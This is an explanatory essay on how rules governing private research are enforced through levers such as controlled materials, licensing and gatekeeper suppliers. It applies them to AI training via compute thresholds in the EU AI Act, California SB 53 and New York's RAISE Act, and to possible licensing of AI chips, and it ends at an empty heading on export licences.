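# Levers that made rules on private research enforceable, and which of them work on AI training

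## Why rules on private research are hard to enforce

Private research is research that a company or individual pays for and carries out on its own premises for its own ends. Most rules on research, such as those on human subjects and dangerous germs, developed around universities and state laboratories. They reach private researchers unevenly, because a rule can be enforced only where somebody can find out about the work and act on it. A lever is any means an authority uses to get a rule obeyed, and the levers on private research have mostly worked by withholding something the researcher needed. Governments that want to regulate how companies train AI models face the same difficulty, because training happens inside private data centres and outsiders usually learn of it when the company releases a product.

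### The Facebook experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For some users, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. For others, the same applied to negative posts, and control groups lost posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and that the reverse held for people who saw fewer negative posts. The effects were tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about a tenth of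 a percentage point.

Facebook did not ask users before running its mood-manipulation experiment on them. The paper reporting the experiment treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but Robinson Meyer (2014), in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood-Manipulation Experiment*, noted that the word "research" was added to that policy only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

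The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, requires informed consent and prior approval from an institutional review board, an ethics committee that most research universities maintain. A university psychologist with a federal grant therefore could not have run the Facebook study the way it was run. But the rule is tied to federal funding, and *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) describes private companies outside drugs, medical devices and biologics as mostly exempt. Cornell University, where two of the three authors worked, at first named the Army Research Office as a funder, then corrected itself to say the study had no external funding. Facebook was not seeking approval for a drug or device, so it did not have to submit data to a regulator for that purpose. It also needed no controlled material or licensed laboratory, and it already had the subjects,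 servers and software.

Cornell's review board was the one remaining point of contact with the rules. According to Meyer, Cornell stated that Jeffrey Hancock, its professor on the paper, had seen only results from an experiment that was already over, and the board concluded that no review was necessary. (The paper itself credits all three authors with designing the research, which sits awkwardly with that account.)

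The remaining check was the journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which asks authors to follow the Common Rule. It received the manuscript in October 2013, 21 months after Facebook had stopped altering users' feeds for the study. Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper, told The Atlantic that the study had worried her until the authors assured her that their review board had approved it. The paper caused an outcry when it was published in June 2014, and some critics called for a retraction. PNAS kept the paper but published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which editor-in-chief Inder Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had been under no obligation to follow the Common Rule, and that its methods "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent.

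One law might still have applied to Facebook. Maryland had extended the Common Rule to all research in the state, whoever paid for it, and two law professors there, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, urged the state's attorney general to act. Facebook replied that the law did not cover its work. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* (2014) took the company's side. The Common Rule defines research as investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and the article objected that, on Grimmelmann's reading, a firm would need ethics approval to compare two headlines or hold a cola taste test. This is a fair objection to the law's drafting, since a rule on all private research covers a vast amount of harmless work. It is a weaker defence of Facebook's experiment, which was published in a scientific journal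 and made a claim about human emotions in general. Even if the professors had succeeded, it would have been more than two years too late to protect the users, and Maryland would still have needed some way to learn of the next experiment.

The public learned of Facebook's test only because it was published. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) argues that the controversy would never have arisen had Facebook kept the test for its own use. Technology firms constantly test changes on their users (Google once ran 41 experiments to choose a shade of blue), and lawyers usually read the Common Rule as excluding such work from its definition of research. *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, by Fiske and Robert Hauser, calls commercial experimentation "ubiquitous and invisible". Publishing therefore exposes a company to a risk it could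 avoid by staying silent. The ethicist Michelle N. Meyer, whose response to the critics features in Relias Media's *Special Report*, warned that harsh criticism could drive such studies underground.

This difficulty extends well beyond social media, because research can stay inside a company. By contrast, customers buy a finished product, rivals take it apart, and an official can demand to see it before it goes on sale. Research may produce knowledge or a tool that only the company uses, so an authority that waits for something to reach the market may wait until long after the risky part is over.

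### Five levers

Rules on private research have nonetheless held in some fields, through five levers:

- Controlled materials: the state lets only licence holders possess certain pathogens, nuclear materials or drugs, and suppliers must refuse everyone else.
- Public money: a funder attaches conditions to its grants and can stop paying.
- Acceptance of data: a regulator that must approve a drug or pesticide before sale can disregard studies that broke the rules, which leaves the company with nothing to show for them.
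- Publication and patents: a journal can turn down a paper, and a government can refuse a patent or order an invention kept secret.
- Licensed premises: some work is lawful only in buildings that inspectors have passed, and the authority can shut them.

All five levers work mainly by refusing researchers something their work requires, whereas a penalty punishes a breach after someone has found it. In some cases a third-party gatekeeper, such as a supplier or a journal, does the refusing instead of the state. How well a lever works depends partly on whether the researcher can do without the thing refused. Facebook in 2012 could do without everything these five levers could withhold.

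### Training, internal use and release

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these weights, which begin more or less at random. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a general-purpose model. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

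A training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which the company buys or rents from a cloud provider, and enough electricity to run and cool them. It also needs data, which companies copy from the web, license from publishers or generate with earlier models, and staff who know how to keep the computation going for weeks. Chips and power mostly come from outside suppliers, so they are the obvious places to look for something an authority could refuse.

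Compute, the amount of computing power that goes into a model, has a simple unit. One operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the usual abbreviation for a count of them is FLOP, for floating-point operations. The total for a run is

$$\text{operations} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{share of peak achieved} \times \text{seconds}.$$

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, 30,000 of them would perform $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second and reach $10^{26}$ operations in about 96 days. The chips alone would draw about 21 megawatts. The same chips would reach $10^{25}$ operations in under ten days.

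A second way to count operations uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active at every step, would pass $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Both methods need figures that the developer holds and seldom publishes, so outsiders can only estimate the total, although a cloud provider that rents out the chips could supply most of the figures for the first method.

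Once a model is trained, the company can copy it across its own servers and use it internally to write code, run experiments or help build the next model, all without telling anyone. Release, or deployment, means making the model available to people outside the company, either through a website or paid interface that the company controls or as open weights, which anyone can download and run and the company cannot recall. California's Senate Bill 53 makes the same distinction. In the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and giving it to an outside tester for evaluation does not count.

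### Laws that count operations

Three laws now use compute thresholds, which impose a legal duty when AI training exceeds a set number of operations. Legislators like these thresholds because they cover the largest AI projects without covering the taste tests in the Maryland dispute. Developers can also work out before a training run whether the duty will apply. However, a fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more from each operation.

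| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than $10^{25}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{26}$ |
| Duty tied to training itself | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it | None for a particular run | Large developers must have a disclosure statement on file before they develop a model in the state |
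| Internal use | Largely outside the Act | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, by default every three months | Same as California |
| Release | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a transparency report at or before release | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
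| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under Article 51 of the EU Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Under Recital 97, a developer's duties also do not extend to a model it uses purely for internal processes, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. A company could therefore train a model far above the threshold and owe the Commission very little until it had a product or service to sell.

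The two American laws share most of their definitions. Both count the original run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Both also reserve the heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", a company above the threshold whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must by law publish and follow a framework, which it writes itself, for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. The fines for a missing report also apply only to large frontier developers. A young company with billions in investment and little revenue could therefore train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, be required to publish a transparency report, and face no fine under those clauses for failing to do so.

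Under SB 53, the developer does the count itself. California's legislators evidently saw that this was a weak spot, and the law instructs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year and to consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has since opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits.

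None of these rules requires a permit. If a permit is required, the work is unlawful until an authority approves it, and the authority may refuse. Under a duty to notify or report, a company must give the authority certain information by a deadline, but it decides for itself whether to proceed and may continue in the meantime. In the EU, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but it cannot approve or reject a training run beforehand. California has no such power either, and in the United States, requirements to get permission before training exist only in bills.

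New York comes closest to requiring a licence. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its principal owners and three contacts. The regulator may ask for more, but the section sets no safety test. A company that fails to file risks a penalty after notice and a hearing. When reporters asked how the state would use its enforcement powers, a spokesperson declined to give details, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. A developer that trains its model elsewhere and neither releases nor runs it in New York has nothing to file.

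## Five questions to ask of a lever

All three of the laws on AI training rely on fines, and a fine works only on a company that expects to lose by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968. An offender who calculates will break a rule when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A fine therefore deters only if

$$p \times F > G,$$

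where $p$ is the chance that the authority catches and fines the company, $F$ is the size of the fine and $G$ is what the company gains from the breach.

### What a fine has to outweigh

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion risks a fine of at most €1.5 billion. If the company puts its chance of paying that much at 20%, the expected cost of a breach is €300 million. If skipping a required safety evaluation would bring a product to market some months earlier, and that head start is worth €1 billion, the company gains €700 million on average by breaking the rule.

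The table gives the expected cost for the same company at other fines and other chances of detection.

| Chance of paying | Fine of 3% (€1.5 billion) | Fine of 6% (€3 billion) | Fine of 10% (€5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €150 million | €300 million | €500 million |
| 20% | €300 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| 50% | €750 million | €1.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| 100% | €1.5 billion | €3 billion | €5 billion |

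Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection doubles the expected penalty. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the EU could match a €1 billion gain by raising its ceiling to 10% of turnover and catching one breach in five, or by keeping the ceiling at 3% and catching two in three. But the chance of detection cannot go above 100%, so at a 3% ceiling no amount of inspection deters this company from a breach worth more than €1.5 billion.

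Becker's argument implies that a state should set fines as high as it can and save on detection, since inspectors cost money and fines bring it in. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation that reviews this literature, gives the usual reasons why that fails. An offender cannot pay more than it has. If every breach carries the maximum fine, a company that has already committed a small breach has no reason to avoid a large one. Prison avoids the first problem, but it costs the state far more than collecting a fine.

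A ceiling based on turnover has the same gap as the revenue test in the American laws. A developer with €5 billion in the bank and €100 million in sales faces only the EU's flat maximum of €15 million, and at a 20% chance of detection its expected fine is €3 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter a breach worth $2 million even if the state caught every violation.

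The real figures are probably lower still, because the Commission must find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it may impose less than the maximum fine. If it detected 20% of breaches, proved half of those and imposed a third of the maximum, the €300 million would fall to €50 million.

Detection is usually the weak point in enforcing rules on research, as the Facebook experiment showed, and a harsher law does little to improve it. The No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 let US prosecutors charge people who shared copyrighted works online even if they made no money from it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, judges that the act could not return copying to its level before computer networks, because enforcement did not receive matching money or priority.

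### Why refusal does not depend on the sum

A company that cannot get something its research requires cannot do the research, whether the result would be worth €1 million or €100 billion. The authority does not have to discover the project afterwards, prove who ran it or argue about the size of a fine. However, a company that expects a larger gain will spend more on looking for a way round the refusal.

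Smaller fines are enough when a rule relies on a private supplier to refuse an order, because the supplier has much less to gain from the forbidden work than the buyer does. Suppose a supplier would make €20 million profit on an order that is worth €1 billion to the buyer. At a 20% chance of detection, the supplier would expect to lose money on the sale if the fine were above €100 million. Deterring the buyer directly would take a fine of more than €5 billion.

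The state's choice between detection and fines also affects how carefully suppliers check. Huang considers a state that catches more wrongdoers but fines each of them less, so that the expected fine stays the same. The state then also discovers more of the gatekeepers who let them through, so gatekeepers with a duty to block wrongdoers will take more care. Catching fewer wrongdoers and fining them more may have the opposite effect. For gatekeepers whose duty is to report, Huang finds that more detection could make them either more or less careful. So where a rule relies on suppliers to refuse, spending on detection prevents more violations than multiplying the chance of being caught by the fine would suggest.

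### Kraakman's conditions

The standard account of when to make third parties do this work comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it but could have stopped it. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He called the arrangement gatekeeper liability: the law penalises private parties who could have disrupted the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain quotes his four conditions, which in plainer words are these:

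1. The misconduct is serious, and no workable penalty on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. Private parties have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Huang's summary of the same paper has three conditions (efficacy, cost and incentive) and treats incentive almost the opposite way, as something a suitable gatekeeper must already have. Both versions make sense as answers to different questions. If suppliers already refuse bad customers to protect their reputations, the law adds little. If they have no such motive, the state will have to police every one of them. The best suppliers to compel are those with some reason to refuse bad customers, but not enough to do it without a legal duty.

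Kraakman also distinguished three jobs. A whistleblower tells the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to watch and influence what it does. Refusal is mostly the bouncer's job, so it needs a test that a sales clerk can apply. A clerk can check whether a customer holds a licence more easily than judge whether the research is dangerous.

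*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target and an intermediary. It defines intermediaries broadly, to include auditors, campaign groups and even states. Intermediaries may act for pay, from conviction or because a law obliges them. The paper lists four things they can bring: operational capacity (which includes access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy.

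The two accounts differ on independence. For Kraakman, accountants and lawyers are useful because they work closely with the client and can threaten to quit. For Abbott and colleagues, a monitor is credible only if it is independent of the target, and one that the target pays may become too responsive to the target's needs. Huang recounts that after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, the law professor John Coffee argued that the same closeness had made the auditors fail, because they were policing a customer they wanted to keep.

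Neither account was written with research in mind. Kraakman's third condition combines several separate questions, including whether the wrongdoer needs the gatekeeper. Abbott and colleagues consider targets that shop around for a friendlier auditor, but say little about targets that could do without one. Both accounts focus on intermediaries, but in some of the strongest cases the authority itself controls what the researcher needs, such as grant money or permission to use a building.

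### The five questions

The questions below expand on Kraakman's third and fourth conditions and apply equally to a private supplier and to a state that refuses directly.

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research need the thing? | The work stops without it | The work goes on, perhaps more slowly |
| Do few hands hold it? | A handful of holders, all within the law's reach | Many sellers, or some in countries that will not cooperate |
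| Can a breach be seen? | The forbidden work leaves a trace that an outsider can check | Only the researcher knows |
| Can the holder refuse, and will it? | It controls supply, and loses more by selling than by refusing | It has already handed the thing over, or lives on the customer's fees |
| Can the researcher find a substitute, now or in a few years? | None exists, and making one would take many years | One is on sale, or getting cheaper every year |

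**Does the research need the thing?** The test is whether the researcher could carry on after being refused it. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to verify its accounts, so an auditor who resigns can hold up the sale. Facebook would have carried on with its experiment if a journal had refused in advance to publish it. Prestige, patents and other things a company would like once the work is finished are easy to confuse with things the work needs. Refusing them reduces the reward for the research, but the company can still do it.

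**Do only a few suppliers control it?** Every additional supplier gives a refused customer another try. Suppose each supplier spots a bad customer 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one supplier, a bad customer has a 20% chance of success. With two to try, the chance is 36%, and with five it is 67%. The customer risks nothing by trying again unless the law punishes failed attempts or makes suppliers tell each other about them. The law must also be able to reach the suppliers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes making companies that rent out computing power help enforce AI rules, warns that AI work could move to countries with laxer oversight unless several governments act together.

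**Can a breach be seen?** Both the researcher's forbidden work and the supplier's forbidden sale are breaches, and the sale is often easier to find because it leaves invoices and delivery records. Whether suppliers check their customers depends partly on the law, and a rule that treats a careful supplier worse than one that never checks discourages checking. In two American cases in the 1990s, people sued online services over defamatory messages that users had posted. CompuServe won in 1991 because the court believed, wrongly according to Zittrain, that it could not screen what users uploaded. Prodigy lost the main argument in 1995 because it did screen. The Prodigy court acknowledged that the company might now prefer to become more passive, and Congress overrode the decision the following year.

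**Can the holder refuse, and will it?** A seller can refuse only before delivery, whereas a landlord or a provider of a continuing service can cut a customer off halfway through. Whether the holder will refuse is harder to judge from outside. Factory auditors, for example, often take their fees from the factories they inspect. Abbott and colleagues show how intermediaries can fail with the case of a Karachi factory that burned in 2012, soon after accredited private auditors had certified it. Their follow-up article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), stresses that it matters how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. The threat of liability may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Eckstein and Shapira, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, find that outside firms hired to help companies obey the law rarely answer for the failures they miss. Coffee proposed setting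 penalties for gatekeepers as a share of their annual revenue, so that the penalty grows with the business they are tempted to protect.

**Can the researcher find a substitute, now or in a few years?** In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to swap music and films. Zittrain reports that the ruling had no practical effect on how people obtained and used such software. Early file-sharing programs happened to rely on a central website or service that a court could shut down, but programmers designed newer ones to work without that gatekeeper.

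A substitute may also be a more efficient way of doing the same work. Suppose that training a certain model takes 30,000 chips today and that better methods halve the number each year. After three years the job takes 3,750 chips, and a rule that covers only orders of 10,000 or more no longer applies to it. Refusing to sell can speed this up, since customers who cannot buy have a reason to pay for alternatives. This question is therefore worth asking twice, for the day the rule takes effect and for the last year in which it is supposed to work.

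A lever with one bad answer may still work, because law can change some of the answers. Reporting duties make breaches easier to see, and fines on suppliers make them more willing to refuse. Licensing sellers reduces the number of legal ones, though it may also create a black market. Legislators can do little about need and substitutes, which depend mostly on the work itself. If researchers can do without the thing, even vigilant suppliers cannot enforce the rule.

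### When gatekeepers refuse too much

A supplier that is fined for serving the wrong customers but not for turning away the right ones will turn away too many. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US campaign group, argues that the threat of liability makes online companies less willing to host what other people write. The clearest example is banking, where governments penalise banks for handling criminals' money and some banks have responded by leaving Caribbean countries altogether. Huang explains how competition makes this worse. When one bank checks customers slightly more strictly than another, launderers move to the other bank, which tightens its own checks in response, until both are checking more than is worth the cost. The people who lose their accounts include many who were already poor and badly served by banks.

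A second complaint is about cost. Assaf Hamdani, as summarised by Huang, argued that a gatekeeper who cannot tell good clients from bad must charge them all for the risk. The good clients gain nothing from the higher price, so they are the most likely to leave.

The third complaint is about power. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes US regulators that require large firms to police the companies they deal with by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing violations. Van Loo thinks this is promising for agencies short of money, but warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The danger is greater when the policing firm competes with the customer it polices, as cloud companies that also build AI models do.

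Keeping the duty narrow is part of the answer. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have a limited effect on competition because it covers only providers that can support very large AI projects, and customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Checks that wrongly refuse 1% of customers would turn away 1,000 out of 100,000 ordinary buyers, but probably none of 50 very large ones. The state could also review each of 50 decisions, but not 100,000.

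The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a gatekeeper pays for any wrongdoer it lets through, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a supplier that has done the required checks can accept an unusual customer without putting the company at risk. Huang favours moving towards negligence where refusals hurt outsiders or where gatekeepers compete to push wrongdoers onto each other.

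Narrow scope and a negligence rule do less to limit market power. A lever works best when few suppliers control a product, but they can then favour their friends and charge what they like. The most direct remedy is to have a public authority decide who may buy, give reasons and hear appeals. The supplier then only has to check a licence, and a customer who has been wrongly refused knows whom to challenge.

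## Licences to possess dangerous materials, and AI chips

In the United States, a public authority already decides who may hold dangerous germs, so a supplier only has to check that the buyer is registered. The Federal Select Agent Program covers roughly sixty "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. They include the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola virus and botulinum toxin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme with the Department of Agriculture, and its main rules are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

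### How the select agent rules work

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with links to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. He got them by claiming to run a laboratory. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so federal prosecutors charged him with fraud over the order, and he received probation. In 1996 Congress told the government to control shipments of such agents. In 2002, after someone had posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, Congress extended the controls to possession itself.

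The rules now work as follows:

1. A laboratory applies for a certificate of registration. It names a responsible official, who answers for compliance, and submits plans for security, safety and emergencies. The certificate covers particular agents, activities and rooms, and lasts three years at most.
2. The FBI checks every person who will have access. The law bars, among others, people convicted of or charged with a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also judge whether each person is suitable and keep that judgement up to date.
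3. The programme approves each shipment before it leaves. Only a laboratory registered for that agent may receive it, and the recipient must confirm its arrival within two business days.
4. The laboratory keeps an inventory and a log of who enters. Inspectors may arrive without notice, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately.
5. Anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registration faces up to five years in prison. The programme can also suspend or revoke a registration, and the government can impose civil fines.

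Since unlicensed possession is the offence, a prosecutor does not have to show what research the holder did, who paid for it or whether it endangered anyone. The duty depends on possession rather than funding, so a company that funds its own research needs the same certificate as a university with a federal grant. This avoids the gap in the Common Rule that left Facebook free to experiment.

The programme mostly does not judge the research either. A few "restricted experiments", such as making a listed germ resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval. Otherwise, a registered laboratory may do any research that falls within the activities on its certificate.

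The programme has denied large institutions access to select agents. In 2007 the CDC stopped all select agent work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, and the university later paid $1 million. In 2019 the CDC halted such work at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick over problems decontaminating waste water.

According to the programme's annual reports, a little over 230 organisations held registrations in the early 2020s, down from nearly 300 in 2015. Laboratories typically reported around 200 releases a year, nearly all of them possible exposures of their own staff, and a handful of losses. Inspectors can visit each organisation every few years because so few are registered.

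### Where the licence fails

Lists of controlled agents lag behind what researchers can make. In 2017 a team at the University of Alberta, working with the drug company Tonix, announced that it had built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments bought by mail order for about $100,000. Horsepox is harmless to people but closely related to smallpox, and the work showed that a laboratory could make a virus of this family without obtaining a sample. Canadian law governed the experiment, but the American list of select agents would not have stopped it, because the list does not include horsepox. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list either, although in 2021 the CDC added laboratory-made combinations of it with the original SARS virus.

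**Insiders.** The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick, had mailed the spores that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a licensing requirement would not have stopped Ivins, because he already had lawful access to everything he needed. The suitability checks for Tier 1 agents, introduced in 2012, are meant to reduce this risk, but they depend on colleagues noticing and reporting warning signs.

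**Laboratories that never register.** Federal inspectors visit laboratories that have registered, so it was a city employee who found an unlicensed one in Reedley, California. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside, a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests was keeping nearly a thousand mice and many vials, some labelled HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The CDC found labels for at least 20 infectious agents but no select agents. A House committee later complained that the agency had refused to test the samples, and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola". Prosecutors charged the man who ran the business over the test kits and false statements to officials, not over the germs.

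Research on Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, needs a similar licence, but here the government also examines the research itself. A scientist who wants to study one of these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration and, in the ordinary procedure, submit a protocol whose merit the health department assesses. Congress shortened the procedure in 2025 for some researchers, including many with federal grants. Examining the research gives the state more control, but tight control of a material can also hold up harmless and useful work. From 1968 until 2021 the University of Mississippi was the only lawful source of cannabis for American research, and scientists complained for years that its product was very different from what people smoked.

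### Chips against the five questions

The nearest thing in AI training to a select agent is the specialised chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for regulating AI through compute. The 19 authors, several of them then at OpenAI, compare compute with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so an authority can hardly keep them from anyone. Compute differs in four ways:

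- It is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- It is excludable, meaning that a seller can physically withhold chips from a customer.
- It is quantifiable, because operations and chips can both be counted.
- Few companies make it. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits.

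These properties correspond to most of the five questions, but not all. Excludability means that the holder can refuse, but not that it will. None of the four properties covers substitutes, which Sastry and colleagues discuss separately among the limits of their approach.

| Question | Select agents | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research need the thing? | Yes, for work on that agent | Yes for the largest models, less so for small specialised ones |
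| Do few hands hold it? | About 230 registered organisations, though some agents also occur in nature | Few companies make chips, but a great many own them |
| Can a breach be seen? | Possession is the breach, but a vial is easy to hide | A large cluster is hard to hide, but owning one at home is legal |
| Can the holder refuse, and will it? | The programme can refuse, suspend and revoke | The maker can refuse before sale and loses revenue if it does |
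| Can the researcher find a substitute? | Unlisted relatives, and increasingly synthesis | Older chips, smuggled chips, home-made chips, better algorithms |

The strongest case for licensing AI chips is that few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for large training runs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. No pathogen has a supply this concentrated. But once the chips leave the factory, they spread across cloud companies, universities, banks and start-ups around the world.

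### How many chips a run takes

Whether a chip licence could be narrow depends on how many chips the regulated work needs. An H100 at 40% of its peak delivers about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, or $3.1 \times 10^{21}$ in 90 days. A 90-day run at the American threshold of $10^{26}$ operations therefore takes about 32,000 chips, and one at the European threshold of $10^{25}$ takes about 3,200.

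Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and the closely related H200, peak at about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at the same 16-bit precision. At 40% of peak, a Blackwell chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, so the counts fall by 60%.

| Length of run | H100s for $10^{26}$ | Blackwells for $10^{26}$ | H100s for $10^{25}$ | Blackwells for $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
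| 90 days | 32,200 | 12,900 | 3,200 | 1,300 |
| 180 days | 16,100 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 640 |
| 365 days | 7,900 | 3,200 | 790 | 320 |

The least certain input to these counts is the share of peak speed that chips reach in training, since assuming 30% instead of 40% raises every figure by a third. The counts are still accurate enough to show whom a licence would affect. At roughly $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, a 90-day run above the American threshold needs around half a billion to a billion dollars' worth of hardware, which few organisations can afford. A run above the European threshold needs about $50 million of Blackwells, which many companies and some universities can afford. Nvidia has since begun selling a faster generation, Vera Rubin, and each doubling of useful speed halves the number of chips needed.

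A developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A rule that covers purchases of 10,000 Blackwells or more would catch a 90-day run of $10^{26}$ operations but miss the same run spread over six months. Few companies racing to release their next model would accept the delay, but a developer hiding from a regulator might.

US export rules measure the chip rather than the training run. They use total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and a Blackwell's is about 40,000. TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, but the laws on training count them equally. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second at 8 bits, so a developer that trained at 8 bits instead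 of 16 would reach a legal threshold in about half the time, even though the chips would do no more work as measured by TPP.

### How chips differ from germs and uranium

The strongest objection to treating AI chips like select agents is that almost every use of the chips is lawful. Very few people have a good reason to keep plague bacteria, and enriched uranium goes mainly to reactors, a few research facilities and weapons. The chips used to train a frontier model are also used to forecast weather, search for drugs and answer customers' questions. Possessing a select agent is therefore a good sign of what the holder is doing, but possessing 5,000 chips shows only that the holder has a large computing budget.

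Chips are also not used up. A reactor consumes its uranium, so its operator has to buy more, and the supplier can refuse. A company that has bought 32,000 chips can do one large training run after another for years, and the seller has no further say. Examining the chips afterwards does not reveal what they computed unless somebody kept records.

The existing stock of AI chips is very large. Licence applications for sales to China alone covered 3.4 million chips in about six months. A rule on new sales would leave everyone who already owns a large cluster free to train. In 2002 Congress faced a smaller version of this problem with germs already in laboratory freezers, and ordered every holder to declare them within 90 days. Owners of large clusters could be required to make a similar declaration, which would be easier to check because a cluster is harder to hide than a freezer. The stock also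 ages. If useful speed per chip doubles every two years, a cluster that can reach a threshold in 90 days today will look modest in six years.

No American law requires a licence to own AI chips inside the United States, however many. A US company may buy 100,000 of them without telling the government. The law does control exports, and these controls are a useful test of whether refusing access works, though they restrict foreign researchers and not domestic ones.

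### How export licences have held

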